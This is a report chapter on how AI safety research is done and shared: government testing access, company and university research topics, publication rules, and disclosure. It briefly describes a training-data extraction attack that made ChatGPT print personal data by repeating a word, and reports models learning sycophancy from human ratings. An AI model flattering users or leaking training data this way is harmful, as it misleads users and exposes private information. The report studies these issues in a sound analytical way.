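The British government's AISI also tests American models only under voluntary agreements with the companies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company as one of the first to make such agreements with both the American and British governments.

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic had given similar American bodies access and had never before left AISI out of its pre-release tests. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The Financial Times cited British officials who saw signs of a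 "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

Anthropic and OpenAI announced more models on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico, citing unnamed sources, reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had responded to ITPro when it published its article. If the official is right, either American testers had finished with Astra before AISI got early access to it, or the policy allowed exceptions.

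In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The announcement didn't name all the models, as The Indian Express noted, so it doesn't show whether AISI had received the ones in dispute. Narayan was confident that testing would continue, but said a country that relies on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

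Laws could require some of the access that now depends on companies' consent. From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research. These audits will check whether a developer complies with its obligations, which is narrower than letting researchers pursue their own questions about its models.

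## Which safety questions get studied

Companies concentrate their published safety research on alignment and on testing models. Universities study these too, and publish far more than companies on ethics and bias. Neither publishes much about how AI affects the people who use it, although companies have the usage records to study this. Commercial pressure may explain some of these differences and gaps, but researchers' beliefs about which risks matter most and the cost of experiments with people probably contribute too.

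### Topics of company and university papers

Strauss and colleagues compared five companies with six American universities, sorting 1,178 safety papers from these institutions into eight categories. A language model assigned each paper to one category based on its title and abstract.

| Category | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| Testing and evaluation | Measuring what models can do, how they behave and where they fail |
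| Alignment | Making models behave as people intend, including work on deception and on models that exploit flaws in how a task is scored |
| Risks in use and model traits | Effects of products on the public, such as addiction, persuasion and sycophancy |
| Ethics and bias | Unfair treatment of groups, and harm to marginalised people |
| Agents | Failures of systems that act on their own or alongside other agents |
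| Interpretability and transparency | Explaining how models reach their outputs |
| Policy and governance | Laws, standards and company practices |
| Privacy and security | Attacks, misuse, theft of weights and leaks of personal data |

Company research on alignment and testing grew quickly over the period. Policy and risks in use remained low among companies' research topics, and agents hardly appeared. Google DeepMind stood out for its work on privacy and security, which Strauss and colleagues link to its interest in selling secure cloud services. Ethics and bias was mainly an academic subject. Strauss and colleagues say in their summary that only academics now study it, but their detailed results support only the claim that academics lead.

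Some papers fit more than one category. Anthropic researchers, for example, found that training on human ratings probably encourages sycophancy, because people sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. Sycophancy is both a fault in training and a risk to users. Several papers on sycophancy and persuasion are counted under alignment or other categories, so the category for risks in use looks smaller than it should.

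Only about 15–35% of the testing papers dealt with real use of AI systems in any depth, according to a check that Strauss and colleagues ran with two language models. The proportion seems to have been similar for companies and universities, so academics also do most of their testing in the laboratory.

Laboratory tests have some gaps. Researchers build them around failures they already know how to measure, and a later model may have seen the questions during training. Testing the model alone also leaves out much of the product around it, such as filters and search tools. A business that uses a model through an API may not get the safeguards of the developer's own app, and has to add its own. Strauss and colleagues found little published research on how often businesses do this, or how well. Only four papers in their database covered moderation and filtering. Judging by the titles, two concern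 Google's advertising and none concerns the filters around a chatbot.

### High-risk uses

Strauss and colleagues also searched all 9,439 generative AI papers, including those not about safety, for words linked to eight high-risk areas. The counts below split credit for joint papers by authorship, and the percentages in brackets are shares of each sector's generative AI papers.

| Area | Universities | Companies | Share that is safety research |
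| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) | 38% |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) | 18% |
| Accuracy | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) | 55% |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and similar behaviour | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) | 38% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) | 28% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) | 85% |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) | 94% |

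In total, 6% of the universities' papers (217) and 4% of the companies' papers (67) touched on at least one of these areas. (The rows add up to slightly more, probably because some papers matched two areas.) Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" the risks of AI in use, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a gap of two percentage points. The five companies could have closed the gap with about 26 more papers over five years, or roughly one per company per year.

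Medicine and misinformation account for the whole gap between universities and companies. Universities published 53 papers on medicine and companies published nine. (The university count is 57 in the paper's text but 53 in its table.) On misinformation, universities published 53 and companies eight. In both areas, the ratio of university to company papers was at least 2.5 times the ratio for their total output. The other six areas combined made up 3.5% of companies' papers and 3.2% of universities'. The share of papers on accuracy, which covers hallucinations (made-up facts) and coding errors, was twice as high for companies as for universities.

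The universities may lead because Stanford, New York University and the University of Washington all have medical schools and hospitals, and all three have had centres that study misinformation. Their researchers would probably have written about medicine and misinformation whatever the companies did.

The search also missed papers. Its medical terms were "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it could easily miss a study of chatbots that advise patients. It also returned papers that have little to do with risk. Fewer than one in five of the finance papers were safety research, and the share across all eight areas was about 40%, judging by the last column of the table.

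More worrying, neither sector wrote much about behavioural risks. In just over five years, the eleven institutions produced only 22 papers on the subject, and Strauss and colleagues found none on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, already faced lawsuits alleging its bots had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. The sample ends in March 2025, and companies have since paid more attention to users. Bo and colleagues cite an OpenAI study of emotional well-being among people who use ChatGPT, and an Anthropic study of how AI affects the learning of skills.

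### Commercial motives and fear of catastrophe

Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' choice of topics to commercial incentives and concern about existential risk. The commercial argument is that alignment training turned language models into assistants people would pay for, whereas a published study of harm to users could lead to a lawsuit. The concern about existential risk starts with writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that advanced AI could escape human control. Researchers who share that fear have good reason to study the model itself before its release, and may see a biased hiring tool as less urgent.

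Both motives lead to work on alignment and testing, so the totals can't show which matters more. Topics where the motives diverge are more informative. The companies' relatively high output on hallucinations fits the commercial explanation, since customers notice invented facts. Anthropic's interpretability research fits the other explanation better, because few customers would pay for it. Comparing Anthropic, whose founders worried about catastrophic risk, with Microsoft, which mostly sells software, could also help, but the sample has only 62 Anthropic papers of any kind, too few to divide reliably among eight safety categories.

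Companies may also simply study what they're best placed to study, such as alignment problems that call for retraining an unreleased model.

Universities have no chatbot to protect, but their tests seem just as confined to the laboratory as companies' tests. Strauss and colleagues suggest that thinking about existential risk spread to universities through centres such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. The explanation may be simpler: tests on a model are cheap, quick and easy to publish, wherever the researcher works.

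Safety papers make up 16% of the companies' output and 12% of the universities', which suggests that companies don't generally neglect safety. However, the definition of alignment includes making models helpful, so some of the 16% is close to ordinary product development. The count of papers also leaves out research that companies don't publish.

### Responsible AI and each company's safety share

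Companies look much less interested in safety when its definition centres on society. For *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024) searched more than 6 million peer-reviewed papers for critical examination of AI's ethical, social and legal dimensions. They found that most companies doing AI research did little or none of this work, and that companies covered a narrower range of topics than academics.

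Ahmed and colleagues also found that company patents rarely cite research on responsible AI, and took this as a sign that the research doesn't reach products. This evidence is weak, because a company can act on a finding about bias without inventing anything it could patent. The study dates from May 2024, and many of the companies in it have never trained a frontier model, so its results are useful mainly as history.

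A company's papers are a poor guide to its daily practice. An engineer who delays a product because its results are biased may never write about it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews 161 studies from 2019 to August 2025 in which researchers interviewed, surveyed or observed people who build AI in companies. It treats responsible AI as everyday decisions and trade-offs, which a count of publications can't measure.

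*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a blog post from January 2026, tries to measure how much of each frontier company's published research is about safety. Its author collected titles from the companies' websites and used a language model to classify each as about safety or not.

| Company | Items | Years | Trend in safety's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 59 blog posts | 2016–2025 | Rising |
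| Anthropic | 86 blog posts | 2021–2025 | Falling |
| Google DeepMind | 233 papers | 2023–2025 | Rising slightly |

People in AI safety generally believe that Anthropic devotes more to safety than the other two. The author calls the falling share of Anthropic's posts that are about safety the biggest surprise in the data, and concludes that its reputation for safety dates mostly from 2023. That conclusion goes too far, because the share can fall while the number of safety posts rises. If a company goes from eight safety posts out of 10 to 16 out of 40, the number doubles but the share halves. The author concedes that something like this may have happened, because Anthropic now writes more about products such as Claude Code.

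Comparisons between the companies are even less reliable. DeepMind's list contains papers, while the other two contain blog posts, and OpenAI seems choosier than Anthropic about what it puts on its blog. OpenAI's list has 59 posts, about six a year, so misclassifying a few titles could change its trend.

### How topics changed at conferences

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Between 2020 and 2025, safety grew from 0.5% of accepted papers to 6.4% and overtook ethics, which stayed between 5% and 7%. The mix of topics within safety also changed. (The numbers of papers in brackets follow from the percentages.)

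| Topic | Share of safety papers, 2020 | Share of safety papers, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability | 55.9% (19) | 32.5% (about 417) |
| Attacks, defences, threats and alignment training | 18% (6) | 60% (about 770) |
| Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems | 17.6% (6) | 0.6% (about 8) |
| All safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |

Interpretability's share of papers fell, but the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold. Silva and Oduro link the growth of the second group to chatbots, which gave researchers something to attack and then to protect. About a third of that group's papers over the six years were on alignment training rather than attacks or defences.

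Adversarial robustness, or resistance to inputs designed to fool a model, was the largest topic among safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2020–2022, according to the 2026 tracker of those papers. Interpretability overtook it in 2023.

Much of the conflict probably comes from definitions. Silva and Oduro classify the robustness of narrow image models as reliability, not safety. Around 2020, a typical robustness paper was about fooling an image classifier, so this rule would exclude many of them. Silva and Oduro count interpretability as safety even on toy models, if it gives general insight into how models work. They found only 127 papers on adversarial robustness at ten conferences, while the tracker found 298 at three, though over two more years.

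The early samples are also small. For 2020, the tracker has 26 safety papers, and Silva and Oduro have 34. If Silva and Oduro had put five of their 19 interpretability papers under another topic, interpretability's share would have been 41% instead of 56%. They mark the shares for years with fewer than 50 papers as unstable, so the size of the fall since 2020 is very uncertain. However, interpretability is the largest topic in both projects over their whole periods, with 35% of safety papers in one and 28% in the other.

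A broader definition changes the results even more. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those of Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, who count robustness and uncertainty in general as safety. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, Silva and Oduro's first screening classed only 27% as safety, nearly a third as reliability, and another third as general machine learning.

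Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers (1.3%) were mainly about scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risk, or ways of controlling a model that might be working against its developers. This seems to be evidence against the idea that fear of catastrophe determines what researchers study. But interpretability and alignment training could also help prevent catastrophes, and some researchers work on them for that reason. Companies describe many of their tests for dangerous capabilities in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Silva and Oduro left these reports out, as did Strauss and colleagues.

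Silva and Oduro focus mainly on racism. They argue that AI safety can't protect everyone while it ignores harm to Black people. In their data, no safety paper names Black communities in its abstract, and only eight mention race at all. They admit that these counts are low partly because they class most research on social bias as ethics rather than safety.

Their better evidence is that only three of 254 papers focused on race describe the racial harm in terms of safety. This pattern holds even among papers about the side effects of safety measures, several of which found that filters for toxic language, or alignment training itself, can harm speakers of African American English. A safety researcher who measures only how much toxic text a filter catches would miss this harm, so the division between safety and ethics can hide faults in the safeguards.

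### Research with people

Safety researchers mostly study models, and rarely the people who use them. Silva and Oduro recorded the methods and types of evidence in each abstract, and a paper could have more than one.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated measurements | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
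| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Systems in real use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Many safety questions can be studied without human participants. But it's hard to find out whether a chatbot makes people dependent on it, or worse at their jobs, without studying the people who use it.

In the survey by Bo and colleagues, researchers in every discipline wanted to do more studies of this kind than they were doing. The main obstacles, scored on a scale from 0 to 4, were time (2.6), funding (2.3) and access to participants (1.8). Worries about careers and publication scored only about 1.

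Technical researchers also valued such studies less than social scientists did. The survey asked how useful different methods would be for four risks, from the loss of programming skills to human extinction. For serious risks that already exist, the fitted model implies that social scientists rated methods involving people above other methods by 0.74 points, and technical researchers by 0.42. For serious future risks, the technical researchers' preference shrank to about 0.1. The result depends partly on the options in the survey. For extinction, one of the methods involving people was to interview teams that had seen powerful systems behave worryingly, which is useful only if such incidents have already happened.

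Cost is the biggest practical problem for academics. One interviewee had planned a $300,000 experiment on how people work with AI, but gave it up after losing a major grant. Another said a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. Computational work is also faster. An academic running a large study with people told a colleague he wanted to go back to benchmarks, which take a few months.

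Finding participants is difficult too. One researcher had to recruit several times because scammers pretended to have the right qualifications. Others struggled to reach doctors and patients, which may be one reason there are so few papers on AI in medicine. Studies in real workplaces depend on partnerships, and by one estimate can take ten times as long and produce a smaller result.

PhD students also need their supervisor's approval. Some interviewees had mentors who opposed research with people, and one student planned to work questions about people into a thesis while making it look like ordinary AI research. A woman in a theoretical field avoided such studies because she feared that colleagues would dismiss them as "woman" research. These are individual accounts, but they help explain why researchers may not use a method they value.

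Universities require an ethics board to approve research on people, which causes delays but protects the participants. Nonprofits and companies often have no such formal review, so their researchers may have nobody to approve a risky study. A manager at a policy nonprofit told Bo and colleagues that the organization solves this problem by funding fellowships for university students, whose work the university then oversees. This also makes the research more independent, though it adds to the work of universities already short of time and money.

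Companies have millions of users and can easily show different versions of a product to different groups, but interviewees questioned whether a company would be neutral about its own product. Two mentioned Facebook's experiment on emotional contagion, published in 2014. To find out whether moods spread, Facebook had changed the mix of emotional posts shown to nearly 700,000 people without asking for their specific consent. The one interviewee from industry said that companies update models too often to test every version with people. Only seven of the 93 survey respondents worked in industry, so most of what the study reports about companies comes from people outside them.

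## What companies publish and withhold

AI companies can withhold the results of their safety research. Their researchers need permission to publish, and the people who grant it consider what rivals could learn from a paper, how it would make the company look, and whether criminals could use it. University researchers rarely need such permission. Their main hurdle is peer review, in which other researchers judge the quality of the work.

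### Company review and peer review

Suppose a company researcher finds a prompt that makes the company's chatbot ignore its safeguards. Companies differ, and they seldom publish their procedures, but a draft paper about the prompt would typically go through these steps:

1. A manager decides whether the result is worth writing up, or whether the team should just fix the fault and move on.
2. Lawyers look for confidential information, ideas to patent, and statements that someone could use against the company in court.
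3. Security staff consider whether the draft would help attackers. They may ask the authors to wait for a fix or to leave out the prompt itself.
4. Senior staff ask what a competitor could learn from it.
5. The company approves the draft, delays it or refuses it, and chooses whether it comes out as a conference paper, a blog post or a few lines in a system card.

Where a company publishes a result affects how much checking it gets. Conferences send papers to anonymous reviewers, most of whom work outside the company. Blog posts and system cards usually have no outside reviewers, and the company decides how much detail to include.

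University researchers normally decide for themselves when a paper is ready, and can post it online the same day. Ethics boards and company sponsors can delay a paper, but they normally can't block it because the findings are unwelcome.

Peer reviewers seldom rerun experiments, and they can't when they have no access to the model. They see only the submitted paper, so they can't tell whether a company ran three studies and submitted only the most flattering one. Academics also leave disappointing results unpublished, often because journals don't want them. But other universities can usually repeat an academic study, which outsiders can't do with a company's study of its unreleased model.

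### Google DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the company had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

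Under a six-month embargo, a finished paper can easily take more than a year to reach a conference. If a team finishes a paper in January, the embargo ends in July, after the May deadline for NeurIPS. The next big conference, ICLR, takes papers in the autumn and meets the following spring. The team could post a preprint in July, but by then the company might have replaced the model the team studied.

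The more serious claims are about papers that were never published. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind held back research showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and research exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The employee who described the OpenAI paper told the Financial Times that DeepMind had worried about seeming to attack a rival. If so, concern for its reputation could lead DeepMind to withhold a safety paper even when the flaws were in another company's product.

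DeepMind replied that it had always been committed to advancing AI research, and that the new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company told the newspaper that the rules spared researchers from working on papers that would never be approved. The same person denied that DeepMind blocked papers about security flaws, and said it published them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws.

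Both sides could be partly right, since a company can publish hundreds of papers a year and still block a few important ones. The accusations come from unnamed people, some of whom had left the company, and the blocked papers aren't available to judge. The embargo is better supported than the claims about particular papers, because DeepMind acknowledged a change of policy in its reply. The change may also have been less sudden than it sounded, since Google's share of the most cited AI papers had already dropped sharply by 2023.

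Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* describes companies withholding some research they might once have shared, which slows the exchange of ideas between them. Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, gave an interview for the article in January 2026.

### Carlini's account

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who moved from DeepMind to Anthropic, made a similar complaint under his own name a month before the Financial Times article. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years. He said he had kept publishing only by forcing his way through, regardless of the rules. He blamed DeepMind's leadership and praised his colleagues and immediate managers.

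Carlini believes that research on security flaws in AI should be open by default, because no single organisation can solve these problems alone. He also wants papers written for scientists, without publicity or a lawyer's hedging. He says DeepMind's leaders didn't share these beliefs.

He points out that he seemed, from the outside, to be publishing normally, so counting papers wouldn't have revealed the problem. A less established researcher might have given up on the same papers, and nobody outside would have known.

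Carlini chose not to describe the specific disputes, so readers can't judge whether DeepMind had good reason to object to any of his papers. He was also unusual in being able to leave over what he called a mild annoyance. But he had little to gain from inventing the disputes, and he wrote under his own name.

He expected Anthropic to be better. After more than 20 hours of conversations with its staff, he concluded that the company keeps its methods for training models and designing products to itself but shares its safety research. He admitted that he had received assurances that others might not get. His account shows what Anthropic promised a well-known recruit before he started, which may differ from how it treats a junior researcher's paper.

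Since then, Anthropic has become more guarded about some of its models. Sherwood News reports that the company limited the full version of Mythos to trusted partners because the model had quickly found thousands of vulnerabilities in widely used software. This is consistent with what Carlini expected, since a company can publish research on a model's dangers while restricting access to the model, but fewer people can then check that research.

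Tighter publication rules may have driven some researchers away from DeepMind. Zeki, a firm that tracks AI talent, found that 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki's researchers suggested that the tighter rules had weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs startups new data show* (2026). But the current and former employees Nolan (2026) interviewed for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* blamed aggressive recruiting, frustration at falling behind, burnout, and the chance to own shares in companies about to go public. None of those she quotes mentions publication rules.

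Nolan also reports that Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive in August 2026, and that some staff expect DeepMind to lose independence from Google. Google says DeepMind will keep its autonomy in research. If the staff are right, commercial objections to papers could carry more weight.

### AI startups that have never led a paper

Many AI companies have no publication record to restrict. In July 2026 Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and John Ioannidis posted *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, a preprint about 317 AI companies worth more than $1 billion each. They counted papers that a company had led, leaving out those it had only contributed to. Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* gives the results:

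| Companies | Number | Share of papers | Share of citations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 5% | 16 | 59.9% | 92% |
| Others that led at least one paper | 135 | 40.1% | 8% |
| Never led a paper | 166 | 0% | 0% |

(The second row follows from the other two.)

OpenAI had 39.4% of the citations. Megvii, a Chinese facial-recognition company, had 26.6%, and Hugging Face had 6.9%. Citations build up over many years, so these percentages partly reflect what companies published when the field was more open and don't measure how much OpenAI shares now.

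Only a minority of employees at these companies write papers. Of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees, eight had written five or more of the papers in the study. Of the 1,988 company authors in the study, 38% also held posts at universities or research institutes.

Ioannidis had earlier coined the term "stealth research" when he criticised Theranos, a blood-testing company that raised money on claims it had never published evidence for. Many of the 166 companies may simply sell products built on other firms' models and have done no research worth publishing, so comparing them to Theranos is too harsh. Anyone can also try a chatbot and see whether it works, which patients couldn't do with a blood test. The comparison fits better when a company claims that its internal tests show a model is safe, because customers can't check the claim.

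The researchers found almost no correlation (0.017) between a company's value and the number of papers it had led. They infer that investors almost entirely ignore a company's academic record. If so, a startup has little financial reason to publish, except to attract staff who care about publishing.

The preprint hasn't been peer reviewed. It misses work that companies circulated only internally and papers by staff who didn't name their employer. It covers only startups, so it excludes Google, Microsoft and Meta, which have published a great deal.

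### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores what companies disclose about their main models, whether in papers, on websites or in reports to the Index. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth a point: 34 on the data, computing and labour that go into a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on how people use it and what happens afterwards. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that the average score had fallen from 58 in 2024 to 40.69.

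The fall looks like a broad retreat into secrecy, but the companies in the Index changed between the two editions. Five of the 14 companies from 2024 left, and four joined. The nine in both editions scored as follows:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
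| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| **Average** | **55.3** | **49.2** | **−6.1** |

The nine companies scored in both years fell by about six points on average, roughly a third of the overall 17-point drop. The rest came from the change in which companies were scored. The five that left had scored well in 2024, averaging about 63, while the newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

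Even the six points depend heavily on Meta and Mistral. The other seven companies gained 1.6 points on average because IBM and Writer rose, though the other five fell.

The indicators also changed, and only nine of the 100 stayed the same. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new ones and adapted the other 36 from old ones, often making them stricter. For example, a company could once get a point for clearly describing several things its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it deliberately trained for. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the Index team, mentions the change in criteria but still describes the lower scores as a decline in transparency. A fairer test would compare the nine companies on the nine unchanged indicators, though nine indicators are too few to show much about a whole industry.

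The team also gathered information differently in 2025. In 2024 all 14 companies sent in reports, which disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 only seven did, and the team searched public sources for the other six, including Anthropic and Mistral. Part of Mistral's fall may just be because it stopped sending in reports.

Some of the decline is real, however. Meta did send a report, yet lost 29 points, and Stanford HAI notes that Meta never released a technical report for Llama 4. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024, but none of these in 2025. Google published its documents on Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had broken its public commitments. The evidence supports a decline at several important companies, but not a 17-point fall across the industry.

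The 2025 results on testing matter more for safety research, and they don't depend on a comparison with 2024. They cover the models current in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
| --- | --- |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts to repeat the capability tests | 2 |
| Results of risk tests, published when the model came out | 4 |
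| Code and prompts to repeat the risk tests | 1 |
| Outside organisations it contracts to test for risks | 5 |
| Evidence that its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts to repeat the tests of safeguards | 0 |
| Overlap between the training data and the test questions | 0 |

AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI were the only companies that published risk tests on time. Google's delay may explain why it isn't among them. Only IBM released enough for outsiders to repeat its tests, so readers had to take the other companies' results largely on trust.

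IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the Index covers. But IBM is unusual. It sells mainly to businesses, which want evidence that a model is safe to build on, and it estimates that its model cost about $10 million in total. A company that has spent far more on a frontier model has more to lose by explaining how it built the model.

### Competition, reputation and danger

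Companies have three main reasons to withhold research, and outsiders should judge them differently.

| Reason | What it typically covers | When it stops applying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competition | Training methods, data sources, amounts of computing power | When rivals catch up or the method becomes outdated |
| Reputation and legal liability | Faults in products, poor results against rivals, use of copyrighted texts | Possibly never |
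| Danger | Working attacks, ways round safeguards, help with weapons | When someone fixes the flaw, if anyone can |

Competition is a legitimate reason to keep a training method secret for a while. A company that spends heavily on research and gives the results to its rivals may not be able to afford more research. Google's experience with the transformer helps explain this worry. A six-month embargo addresses it fairly well, since the company gets a head start and everyone else can then learn the method. The public also loses relatively little, unless the method would have made other companies' models safer.

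Reputation is a much worse reason to withhold research, because the papers that embarrass a company are often the ones its users most need. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies report capabilities more readily than risks because strong results help sell a model, while published risks can lead to lawsuits. Legal worries also affect what companies disclose about their training data. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case, which gives other companies a reason not to list the books they trained on.

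Companies can justify withholding more for safety reasons than for competitive ones, but the two kinds of reasons apply to different material. A paper can describe a type of attack, report its success rate and explain how to defend against it without including a working example.

The three reasons often apply to the same paper. A study showing that one company's chatbot gives more help with biological weapons than its rivals' do would embarrass that company, and criminals might also learn from it which chatbot to use. The company could honestly cite the danger and also want to avoid the embarrassment. Readers who hear only that a paper was "sensitive" can't tell which reason was decisive.

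### Withholding dangerous findings

The best argument for secrecy is that nobody can take back a published attack. A criminal needs only one working method, while defenders may need months to update every system it threatens. Website owners could eventually fix the flaws in PHP, but a developer can't fix copies of a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Publishing a method that strips the safeguards from such a model would help attackers for as long as anyone used the model.

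Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the company responsible and give it a fixed time to act, often 90 days, before they publish. In 2023, Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, found that when ChatGPT was asked to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, it eventually started printing passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, which gave the company time to respond. Other researchers could then look for the same flaw elsewhere.

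A fixed deadline also keeps temporary secrecy from becoming permanent. When a company finds a flaw in its own model, no outsider sets a deadline, and the company may be the only one that knows about the flaw.

The case against secrecy is that outsiders can't check a company's safety claims if they see only the results it chose to release. Suppose a model does badly on a fraction *b* of its safety tests. If the company publishes a fraction *g* of the good results and a fraction *w* of the bad ones, readers will see this share of bad results:

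*wb* / (*wb* + *g*(1 − *b*))

If a model does badly on 40 of 100 tests, and the company publishes all 60 good results but only a quarter of the bad ones, readers see 10 bad results out of 70, or 14% instead of 40%. The overall picture would be wrong even if every published result were accurate and peer reviewers approved every paper. Readers can't correct for this without knowing how many bad results the company withheld. Honest companies suffer too, because they have no easy way to prove that they withheld nothing.

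The same secrecy can slow defence. If one company finds that a common training method makes models deceptive and doesn't disclose the finding, its rivals will keep using the method. Carlini's argument for openness is strongest here, because another company's unsafe model can hurt people who have never used it.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because readers can check most safety claims without the most dangerous details. A company could publish how many tests it ran, how many the model failed and how serious the failures were, while showing the working attacks only to people it trusts. Government testers and embedded assessors could check whether the summary is accurate, provided they can say publicly if it isn't.

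A company can also prove later that it didn't rewrite a withheld report. It adds a long random number to the report and runs both through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. It then publishes the code. Nobody can work back from the code to the report. When the danger has passed, the company releases the report and the number, and anyone can recompute the code. If even one word of the report has changed, the codes won't match.

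This wouldn't prove that the report was correct or force the company to release it. But if the company also had to state its reason for secrecy and a date for reviewing the decision, outsiders would at least know that the report existed and when to ask for it. It would also be harder for the company to claim that a report was dangerous when it was really protecting its reputation, because it would have to keep explaining why a flaw it claimed to have fixed was still too dangerous to describe.

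## Open models, data and tools

Much of the research on how language models work internally depends on weights that anyone can download. Companies train most of the open models that researchers use, but rarely share the training data. Researchers rely mainly on nonprofits and publicly funded teams for models whose whole history is public.

### What researchers need from a release

A model's weights are enough for most interpretability work. A researcher can run the model on a text, record its activations (the numbers it computes along the way), change some of them and see how the output changes.

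Checkpoints help researchers study how a behaviour formed. Suppose a model flatters its users at the end of training but didn't halfway through. A researcher can test the checkpoints in between to find roughly when the flattery began, then restart training from just before that point with different data to see whether the flattery still appears.

To trace a behaviour to its causes, researchers also need the training data. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, cover several ways to do this. Ai2's OLMoTrace looks for passages in a model's answer that match its training data word for word. A match is easy to check, but it doesn't prove that the text caused the answer. TracIn, which Google researchers published in 2020, instead estimates how much a training text *z* contributed to a behaviour *z′*:

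influence(*z*, *z′*) = Σ*ₜ* η*ₜ* ∇L(*wₜ*, *z*) · ∇L(*wₜ*, *z′*)

Here L is the model's error, *wₜ* its weights at checkpoint *t*, and η*ₜ* the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The gradient ∇L describes how the error changes with each weight. If the gradients for *z* and *z′* point the same way, training on *z* also made the model better at producing *z′*, so the influence is positive. The calculation needs the checkpoints, the data and the training settings, so it's impossible with the final weights alone.

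Training code lets another team repeat a model's training with one thing changed. Few outsiders can afford to do this for a large model, but they can use the code to train a smaller one, or read it to check what the developer did.

Developers rarely release a model together with its training data and code. In the first version of its 2026 AI Index chapter, Stanford HAI sorted 95 notable models of 2025 by type of release. Developers offered 45 through an API, the most common arrangement. They withheld the training code for 80 and made it open source for only four. In 2020, the numbers with open-source and unreleased code had been about the same.

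The second most common arrangement was open weights with no restrictions on use. The Index also has categories for weights with some conditions and for weights limited to research use. A research-only licence is fine for most academics, but it can keep a company from building the results into its safeguards.

### Fully open models

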